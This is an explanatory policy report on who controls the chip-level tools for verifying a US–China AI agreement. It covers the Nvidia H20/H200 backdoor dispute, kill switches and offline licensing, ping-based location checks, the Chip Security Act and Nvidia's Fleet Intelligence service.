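# Who controls the tools for verifying a US–China AI agreement

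## Who builds, runs and can switch off the tools for checking an AI agreement

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep it. An agreement between the United States and China to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would need extensive verification, because a state that complied while its rival secretly did not might end up worse off than if it had signed nothing. Most proposals focus on the specialised chips used to train and run large AI models, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and move.

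Most of those chips are also American designs. Many of the proposed checks would use functions inside them, or devices from the same industry, so the United States would supply much of the equipment used to check both countries. China might suspect this equipment of doing more than its makers admit. It might also object to disclosed functions, such as one that would let an American company turn the chips off. The United States would have a similar problem with Chinese AI chips, since it has no more reason to trust Huawei's equipment than China has to trust Nvidia's.

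### Provers, verifiers and keys

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, uses two terms from computer security. The *prover* is the party whose computers are being examined and who wants to show compliance without revealing secrets. The *verifier* checks the prover's claims. In a US–China agreement each government would be both, though a third party could also be the verifier, as the International Atomic Energy Agency is for nuclear materials.

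The verifier has to establish that the prover's declared computing happened as declared and followed the rules. It also has to establish that the prover did no large undeclared computing, in known or hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues have in mind work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months. A scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest check, because a prover that wants to cheat will look for the check that is easiest to evade.

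Electronic evidence from a chip depends on its *root of trust*, a secret key and a minimal piece of circuitry on which all the device's other security claims rest. When the chip starts up, this circuitry can block any system software that lacks an approved signature, a process called secure boot. The device can also use the key for *attestation*, which means signing a statement about its identity and the software it runs. Anyone who extracts the key can forge such statements. In its *Summary* of a longer paper on verification, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, describes how an attacker could use a stolen key to fake a chip's location. MIRI warns that current chips lack protection against an attacker with a state's resources.

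*Confidential computing* means running code in a protected part of a processor, where the machine's operator cannot read it. To check an agreement, the prover might supply an encrypted AI model and the verifier an encrypted test, after both sides have read the program that will run the test on the model. The hardware would run only that program and sign the result. The verifier would learn whether the model passed, and the prover's model would stay secret. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of this, and the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with the AI developer Anthropic.

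This leaves open who approves the software. Normally the chip's vendor does. Baker and colleagues say in a footnote that it may be feasible to give a verifier that authority by revoking the vendor's keys, but this is a lot to ask of a vendor.

### Tools on the chip, beside the chip and among the staff

Baker and colleagues sort the available tools into three families. *On-chip* tools are functions of the AI chip itself. The chip might log its work and sign certificates, for instance that a particular model was produced from particular code and data. These tools give the most direct view of what the chip did, but both sides have to trust the chip, and comparable features have a poor security record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technology. Engineers can patch some flaws in firmware, the low-level software that controls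 a device, but they usually cannot repair flaws in the circuitry after manufacture. Replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, about as many data-centre chips as the company shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 apiece.

*Off-chip* tools are separate devices. Network taps copy a sample of the data that passes between chips, and sensors record data such as power draw. A separate cluster of trusted computers can then rerun parts of the declared work and compare the results. Engineers can design these devices for security alone and add them to chips already in use. But off-chip tools are less precise, because the verifier has to infer from outside what happened inside the chips. A strict version might also need a device for every chip, which would mean millions of devices.

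Off-chip equipment can also hide spying or sabotage functions. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, open designs, perhaps developed together, and that the prover take apart a random sample of the devices and limit what they can transmit. These steps look much easier for a power meter than for a leading AI processor. But the checking equipment could still include an untrusted chip, because the verifier may want the same model of chip that the prover used in order to repeat the prover's work exactly. Baker and colleagues offer partial remedies, such as having the prover convert its code to run on the verifier's own hardware.

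The remaining family of methods relies on *people*: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses (Google DeepMind listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models). These methods also need little new technology, so governments could start on them soon. It is unclear how well they would work, because a state might confine a violation to a small, loyal, closely watched group, and automation may reduce the number of people who need to know. A strong intelligence service gives a country a special advantage in using these methods, but designing the chips does not.

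### What "US-dominated" means at each stage

American dominance is clearest in chip design. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to *AI chip production*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Google's and Amazon's designs make up much of the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, compared with just over 5% for all Chinese companies at the end of 2025. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI thinks smuggling may be significant but too small to close much of the gap.

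TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins processor and memory, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of proposals for enforcing AI agreements. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). In the same quarter, Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, had 5.4% (Evertiq, *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record*, 2026). These figures cover chips of all kinds, so they understate TSMC's share of advanced chips.

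AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed them data quickly. Only two South Korean firms, SK hynix and Samsung, and one American firm, Micron, make it at scale. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) puts their shares of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding).

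An "American" AI chip is typically an American design that a Taiwanese company made with Dutch machines and, more often than not, Korean memory. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that most of the key suppliers are in countries allied with the United States. That gives Washington influence over them, but much of it works through other governments and companies, and the kind of influence varies by stage of production. ASML's position affects who can make new chips but gives it no control over finished ones. Nvidia can sign a firmware update without foreign help, but secretly changing a circuit at the factory would require accomplices in Taiwan, probably quite a few. Someone with experience of chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about a change to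 an existing design.

China is moving to its own chips. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put domestic suppliers' share of China's AI chip market above half in July 2026, with Nvidia still ahead in training the most advanced models. Huawei's Eric Xu claimed in the autumn that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to *Глава Huawei* (2026), a report from the Russian trade site ServerNews. Xu was describing his own company's sales, but his claim is consistent with Epoch AI's April estimate that Huawei had become China's largest source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed. Two more Huawei AI chips are due in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

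These chips still trail Nvidia's best. Huawei narrows the gap with large clusters and in-house memory, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reports that no Chinese manufacturer produces high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume yet and that Huawei ships its own without saying who makes it.

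Whether a Chinese data centre runs Nvidia or Huawei chips, one side has reason to distrust them. If the chips are Nvidia's, an American verifier has some reason to believe their signed statements, but the Chinese prover has reason to worry about what else the chips do. If they are Huawei's, the prover is comfortable, but the verifier has to rely on statements whose keys and firmware came from the prover's own industry.

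### Five points of control

It is therefore more useful to ask who controls a tool at five separate points than to ask whether it is "American". The last column below gives the answers for an Nvidia chip.

| Point of control | What its holder can do | Who holds it for an Nvidia chip |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Choose the chip's functions, including any that the documentation omits | Nvidia |
| Manufacture | Alter the circuit during production, or stop production | TSMC for the processor; mainly SK hynix, Samsung and Micron for the memory |
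| Keys and firmware updates | Decide which low-level software the chip accepts, at first and after every update | Nvidia, unless an agreement moves the authority elsewhere |
| Data | Read the logs, locations and test results | Whoever the agreement names |
| Power to disable | Stop the chip, or withhold a licence that it needs in order to run | Whoever signs the licences, if the chip requires them |

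Checking a chip at one stage doesn't make it safe at later ones. Even if inspectors are satisfied that it was designed and made honestly, whoever signs its firmware can still change its behaviour afterwards. Banning updates would remove that risk but leave known security holes open.

The points of control also help to distinguish backdoors from privileged access, which are often confused. A *backdoor* is a hidden means of access or control that the equipment's user has not agreed to. In 2025, Chinese regulators raised suspicions that Nvidia's H20 chip had one, which Nvidia denied. *Privileged access* is broader and covers any access, hidden or declared, that one party has and the other lacks. O'Gara and colleagues discuss many declared forms. They suggest, for example, that reliable location reports could allow chips found in countries under export controls to be deactivated. They also want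 access to large-scale AI computing to depend on "commonsense rules, agreed by democratic nations". Beijing would probably object to these proposals even though they are made openly.

A *kill switch* is a function that lets someone disable a chip remotely. It is a backdoor if it is secret, and declared privileged access if it is documented and only one side can use it. Of the eight schemes for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include openly declared kill switches. Three include *offline licensing*, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. Such a chip stops when its licence expires, so declining to renew the licence disables it without anyone sending a command.

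Licensing also shows how a tool with no backdoors can still give one country more power than the other. Suppose both countries install the same American-designed chip, which runs only with a licence less than ninety days old. The designer publishes everything about the chip, and Chinese engineers take apart as many as they like and find that they match the documentation. But the key that signs the licences is kept in California, and the US government could order the company to stop signing them for Chinese data centres. Beijing would have no equivalent power over American data centres, which would still be running when the Chinese ones shut down within ninety days.

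More openness about the design wouldn't help China here, because the problem is who holds the key. One remedy Baker and colleagues mention is to require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Another is to let a small, known group of the prover's own chips sign the licences while the verifier monitors all communication with them. The verifier would then know about every licence but couldn't block any. Those few signing chips would be an attractive target for sabotage, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping spares in highly secure places.

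## The dispute over backdoors in Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips

China and the United States have already argued publicly about hidden functions in AI chips. The dispute began with the H20, a less powerful processor that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits, and later spread to the stronger H200.

### The summons

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20s sold in China and to submit supporting material, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The CAC cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking and location features in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips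 and shutting them down remotely was already mature. In the Chinese text, the CAC described "serious security issues" in Nvidia's chips as already exposed. The English report from the state news agency Xinhua, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), was more cautious, saying only that the chips had "been alleged to pose serious security risks".

US lawmakers had proposed the Chip Security Act, which would have required location checks on exported AI chips. A week before the summons, the White House's AI Action Plan had also recommended exploring such checks. According to Geopolitechs, the most unusual part of the case was that the regulator was reacting largely to something the US government planned to do.

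Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty. Regulators can summon a company when they find significant security risks. Geopolitechs expected Nvidia to face fines of at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. Micron, the American memory maker, failed one in May 2023, less than two months after the review began. Some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to drop Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. The CAC had not opened a review of Nvidia at the time of the summons.

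According to heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, Nvidia had to prove that it did not use backdoors, but the CAC's statement set no standard for what would count as proof.

By 12 August Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging them from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The notices discouraged its use most strongly for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies.

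### Nvidia's argument against kill switches

Nvidia replied on the evening of the summons that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. It then published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, aimed at Washington at least as much as Beijing. Some American policymakers wanted a kill switch in every exported chip, and Nvidia argued that this would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Anyone who gained control of the switch could disable many machines at once, including those in hospitals and air-traffic systems, and the owners could not remove it. Nvidia compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It rejected the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe feature because the phone's owner chooses and controls that feature.

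Nvidia's main historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The chip encrypted its users' communications, but a *key escrow* system held copies of the keys so that the government could read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and the access scheme damaged public confidence. The government had announced the access openly, but that did not make the chip acceptable. Nvidia calls this a backdoor, but in this report's terms it was declared privileged access, which makes the example more relevant to a treaty.

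Nvidia objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge or permission. Two governments could answer much of this objection by agreeing to a shutdown function and telling every data-centre operator about it. Nvidia also argues that such controls create a security risk. A stolen key would be as dangerous under a treaty as under an export rule, so governments would have to deal with that risk through the design, for instance by splitting the key among several holders.

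### What was alleged and what was shown

In its statement, the CAC gave no test results, named no faulty component and described no signal that could trigger a shutdown. It claimed that tracking and shutdown technology was mature, but this concerned Nvidia's ability to build such technology and did not show that the H20 contained it.

Later accounts are no more specific. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the allegations to claims by American experts. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) defends China's caution about Nvidia's chips but mentions only "potential risks", although the discovery of a backdoor would have supported its argument. Nobody appears to have published technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20 or the H200.

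Nvidia has not proved its denial either. It praised independent validation in general terms but cited no independent audit of the H20. Even a clean audit would leave some doubt, because a deliberately hidden function can be very hard to find.

### The H200's detour through the United States

After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider applications one by one, subject to security conditions. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but under the new rule they have to go through the United States for testing before they go to China. The US government charges a 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States, which gives it a share of each sale.

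Fudan University reports that these conditions increased Chinese fears that someone would tamper with the chips or install a backdoor in transit. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so, but the worry is technically reasonable. A person with access to a finished chip could hardly change its circuits, but they might be able to add a component to the board around it or swap the whole module for an altered one. Tampering in an American warehouse during the detour might also take only a small team, whereas changing the design at the factory would take accomplices at TSMC, as Baker and colleagues' source suggested.

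Fudan also objects that accepting tests that only the United States carries out could, from Beijing's perspective, mean recognising Washington's authority over the rules of the supply chain. This objection would apply even if nobody tampered with the chips.

The approvals led to few shipments at first. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, reportedly for up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. House committee records list American licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, with the entries marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to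 China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler does not seem to have caused the delay, as he had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries in August under case-by-case import licences from Beijing, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company had to keep most of its American-approved allowance, which James puts at up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China.

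AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter ending 25 October. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

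American politics may now add to the delay. Betz (2026) reports in *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* that Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, returned as Nvidia's chief executive eleven days after resigning and faces questions in Congress on export controls and other matters. Democrats, who take control of both houses in January, are already investigating Nvidia's sales to China and the government's licensing of them, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*.

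### Who controls an exported chip

Nvidia and TSMC control the design and manufacture of an H200 bound for China just as they do for any other Nvidia chip, but the H200 also spends time in American custody on the way. The fear of tampering in transit concerns this extra step, which was not part of the H20 dispute.

Nvidia also signs the firmware, so the Chinese operator cannot write a replacement. The operator has some protection because it can decide when to install updates and can keep its machines offline so that nobody can send them one directly. But it cannot safely refuse every update, so it has to trust Nvidia's future firmware as well as what Nvidia has already signed.

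Nvidia's denial is less reassuring because a firmware update could add tracking to an H20 that was sold without it, if the chip's operator installed the update. CSIS cites an estimate that an update for rapid location checks would cost a company like Nvidia less than $1 million, though the network of servers that the checks need would cost more. Nvidia might refuse to write such an update, but Congress could require location checks by law.

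Data is less of a problem in an ordinary sale than under a treaty, which would give a foreign verifier at least some access. In a sale, the operator keeps its own logs and no foreign verifier has a right to read any data. Nvidia also says that its diagnostic and bug-reporting software works with the user's knowledge and consent.

Nvidia says that nobody can switch the chip off remotely, and none of the reported export terms adds a way to do so. Washington has shown control only over new shipments. It banned sales of the H20 and later allowed them again, but neither decision turned off chips already running. Beijing has shown similar control over imports, as the stockpile in Hong Kong demonstrates. Controlling chips already in use would require a scheme such as offline licensing.

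### Security concern or industrial policy

Some of Beijing's conduct looks like sincere concern about security. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, had warned the public that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and control devices with remote signals. It suggested using Chinese chips and operating systems in positions that handle secrets. The guidance of August 2025 likewise gave its strongest advice for government and national security work. If Beijing had cared only about sales for Huawei, it would have had little reason to single out those users, since the large internet companies are a bigger market. Beijing also knew that the United States was interested in tracking chips, because the White House had said so publicly.

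The evidence that Beijing was motivated by industrial policy is at least as good. Beijing summoned Nvidia two weeks after Washington lifted its ban on H20 sales and days after trade talks in Stockholm (Chen 2025, *For Nvidia*). By then, two members of Trump's cabinet had said publicly that the H20 was not an advanced chip and that selling it could curb Huawei's growth in China. Beijing had a commercial reason to discourage use of the H20 whether or not it contained a backdoor. CSIS says Beijing had already used American export controls to justify large investments in Chinese chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads, and expects Beijing to use tracking requirements in the same way.

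Trump said in May 2026 that China had not approved H200 purchases because "they want to develop their own". In an article, Fudan University objects that this mistakes effect for cause, because American conditions had made the deals unattractive. That is a fair point about the January rule, but the article also cites the growth of China's chip industry, which supplied more than 41% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, as part of the background to Beijing's caution.

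The import licences of 2026 are hard to explain by fear of backdoors alone. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while it stayed focused on self-sufficiency. If officials had strong evidence that Washington could spy through these chips, they probably wouldn't want ByteDance and Tencent to train models on them. Keeping most of the chips abroad wouldn't prevent spying, since a backdoor would work as well in Malaysia as in Shanghai. But keeping them there would protect Huawei's home market and limit the damage a remote shutdown could do inside China.

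The two motives overlap because dependence on a rival is itself a security problem. Even a Chinese official who was certain that the H200 had no backdoor could worry that Washington would cut off the supply, and domestic chips address both risks. Industrial policy seems to better explain the timing and breadth of the restrictions, while security concerns seem to better explain the special caution about government use. The weight Beijing gives each motive matters for verification. Inspection rights could make American equipment more acceptable if Beijing mainly fears hidden functions. They would help much less if it mainly wants to end its dependence, and it might then insist on Chinese-made equipment however open the American designs were.

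### From export sales to a treaty

China's reluctance to buy H200s is weak evidence about whether it would accept American chips as part of a treaty. Washington designed the chip trade to limit China's computing power, and it set export conditions that no American data centre had to accept. By refusing the chips, Beijing mainly left itself with fewer good ones. Under a negotiated agreement, Chinese engineers could help write the specifications, and American data centres would face the same checks. Refusing would also mean giving up any limits on American AI that Beijing hoped to win.

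The dispute shows why a treaty would need an agreed procedure for handling backdoor allegations. The CAC asked Nvidia to show that its chips had no backdoor, and Nvidia publicly denied that they had one. The two sides had no laboratory they both accepted and no agreed standard of proof. If a treaty left the same gap, either government could suspend inspections by alleging a backdoor without producing evidence. Negotiators would need to settle in advance who may examine the equipment, what kind of finding would count as proof, and whether inspections continue while an allegation is investigated. They could also replace the American testing stop with one where staff from both countries watch the chips from arrival to departure.

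If Beijing keeps favouring domestic suppliers, the checks Nvidia could build into its chips would cover a shrinking share of Chinese computing, even if China agreed to all of them.

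## Chip location checks and the US Chip Security Act

When Beijing summoned Nvidia over the H20, mandatory location checks on exported chips were only a proposal. Days later, a senior American official confirmed that Washington was discussing software or physical changes to make chips easier to track, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Congress is now close to passing a law on location checks, and Nvidia has announced that some of its foreign customers will have to use its tracking software.

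Location verification means estimating where a chip is, usually from how long the chip takes to answer a signed message. American lawmakers want to use it to catch smugglers. Under a treaty, it would confirm that each country's registered chips are still in the data centres that country declared, so that inspectors know which buildings to look at. It can't show what a chip is computing, so audits would have to check that.

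### How a reply's timing limits distance

The check requires a *landmark server*, a computer whose position the verifier knows. The server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back. When the reply arrives, the server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because the number is new each time.

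The signal has to travel out and back, and its speed has a known limit. The round-trip time therefore gives a maximum distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km, and the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server. Suppose the server is in Singapore. The nearest part of mainland China is well over 1,500 km away, so the chip isn't there, though it could easily be in Malaysia. (A cautious verifier would use 300,000 km per second, the speed of light in a vacuum, because radio links can be faster than fibre. The limit is then 1,500 km, which still rules out mainland China.)

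An owner trying to hide a chip can delay its replies, but that only makes the chip look farther away. To look nearer, the chip would have to reply before the challenge arrived or send a signal faster than light. Every millisecond of ordinary delay from routers or the signing process also adds 100 km to the maximum distance, so the chip can't be beyond that limit but is often well within it. Using several servers narrows down the location, because the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each one.

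The location check assumes that the chip itself sent the reply. Someone who extracted the chip's key could put it in an ordinary computer near the landmark server and answer from there, which is the forgery MIRI warns about. Forwarding the challenge to the real chip wouldn't work, because the round trip would measurably delay the reply.

A much easier option for a smuggler is to disconnect the chip from the internet. A chip that doesn't respond to a location check may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken or switched off. Someone therefore has to keep a list of the chips that should respond and investigate in person when one doesn't.

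### CSET's findings on accuracy and cost

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, compares ways of locating exported chips on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Timed challenges ("pings") and physical inspections rate higher than video inspections, inventory software and having owners mail in chips for examination. CSET recommends a centralised ping system, with inspectors following up on suspicious results. Pings are cheaper than inspections and scale better.

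CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Besides the software and the landmark servers, a working system needs people to investigate chips that fail the check.

*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites a CSET figure that puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal in fibre travels 32 km and back in about a third of a millisecond, so very small delays matter. The method can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart, and near a border it may not even identify the country. The Malaysian state of Johor, for example, has many data centres and is just across a narrow strait from Singapore. The method also can't show who is using a chip, a serious gap when Chinese companies can rent computing abroad.

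CSET still thinks the checks would help enforce export controls by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs, but says their shortcomings have received too little attention. The accuracy problem would be worse under a treaty, because verifiers would want to know whether a chip is in a particular building, while export officials mostly want to know whether it is in China. A circle with a 32 km radius could contain dozens of data centres. Pings might show that a chip had left the region, but only inspectors could confirm that it was in the right hall.

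### What the Chip Security Act would require

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of it in March 2026. That version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a country of concern, as far as is practicable with the techniques then available.

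That mechanism can take forms other than a tracker. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier version of the bill, lists periodic on-site audits, pings through a trusted landmark server, and anything else the Commerce Secretary accepts. It also lets a company headquartered in the US certify that its chips are all accounted for, if it keeps secure control of them. An American cloud company could therefore certify its own chips in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor could not.

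Another text, which the House Rules Committee posted in August 2025, would have required every covered chip to permit location verification before export. The March 2026 wording is looser. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, points out that the bill calls the audits "periodic" but doesn't require them to be random, so an owner might have time to move chips back before the auditors arrive.

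Supporters and opponents have also argued over kill switches. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund, claims that the text "explicitly forbids" them. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) A company could still add such a mechanism, and a later law could require one.

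Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who co-sponsors the Act, wants to go further. He earlier told Reuters he planned to combine tracking with a rule that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced AI chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). If those licences were set to expire, this would amount to the offline licensing described above.

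### Its progress through Congress

In July 2026 senators prepared to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence policy bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. The MATCH Act would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment. Beijing condemned the package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

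Support grew in November after the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus on limiting chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last agreement the package needed, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين*. Leaders of both chambers had already accepted the three bills with minor changes and expected to publish the text within days.

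As of 5 December 2026, Congress has not passed the defence bill, so the Chip Security Act is not yet law. It seems likely to become law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but the White House could still press for late changes.

### The argument over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's summary of a November interview with MIT Technology Review, Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

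Foster's account is weak evidence by itself, because it is one side's memory of private conversations and he wants the bill to pass. Nvidia's own product makes the account easier to believe, as does the company's announcement on 30 November that it would make the product compulsory for some customers. The association may be right about determined smugglers, since a system that works for cooperative customers could fail against a well-funded attempt to steal keys. But "infeasible" is hard to defend as a description of tracking in general.

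The association also makes an argument that bears more directly on a treaty, that rushing unproven security features into law "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies", as quoted in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Beijing's reaction to American tracking proposals in the H20 dispute supports this argument. GeoComply, which backs the bill and might gain business from it, says better location verification would be a straightforward win for American security and industry.

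### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's location verification software began as an optional feature. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* carried a Reuters report that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The software would use the chip's confidential-computing functions and time its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*.

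In December 2025 Nvidia announced an opt-in monitoring service that customers would install themselves. Nvidia said that the software could read data but not change how a chip worked, and that its chips contained no tracking hardware. TechSpot noted that Nvidia might therefore see a chip in a forbidden region but would have no way to turn it off.

The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, relies on a small program on each machine that hosts the chips. The program sends data on power use, temperature, workload and faults to Nvidia's cloud. It also collects measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration, signed with a certificate on the chip that depends on Nvidia's root of trust. Another Nvidia service compares these measurements with expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand.

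Nvidia has published the program's source code, so a customer can check what leaves the machine. The customer still has to rely on Nvidia for the result, because the comparison happens on Nvidia's side. Nvidia's technical description explains this identity check in some detail but not how the service estimates location. According to the description, the signed check works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. The H20 and H200, which Washington has recently allowed into China, belong to the older Hopper generation, which the service can monitor but not attest.

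On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service. They will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The service covers more than 100,000 chips, equal to about 2.5% of the data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia didn't say when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse.

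Some buyers will accept this if it gets them chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a sales executive at an American reseller with customers in Malaysia who would gladly adopt the software if it helped them win approval. A Chinese official might be troubled that Nvidia decided to make the service a condition of sale for a whole class of foreign customers less than a year after announcing it as optional, and that it didn't have to change the chips to do so.

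### Who runs the checks

Nvidia controls most of Fleet Intelligence. The company holds the root of trust, runs the service that checks the evidence and, according to PC Gamer, owns the servers that time the replies. Customers see their own results, which BIS can request in an audit. Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive data outside audits. Nobody can use the software to disable a chip.

CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS, rather than the seller, run the landmark servers and the servers that collect reports. This is meant to avoid conflicts of interest, since a chip company has a reason not to find out that a good customer is smuggling chips. A single body would also know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties.

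This would make the system more credible to Congress but not much more credible to Beijing, since the US government would still choose who ran the servers. The Act also covers only chips that leave the United States, not those in American data centres, so China would learn nothing from it about American computing.

### A reciprocal version

A treaty could apply the same checks to both countries. Each government would enter its AI chips in a shared registry, with each chip's serial number, public key and declared data centre. When a chip moved or broke, its owner would have to update the entry. Both governments would receive every signed reply and the time it took, so neither could change the record without the other noticing.

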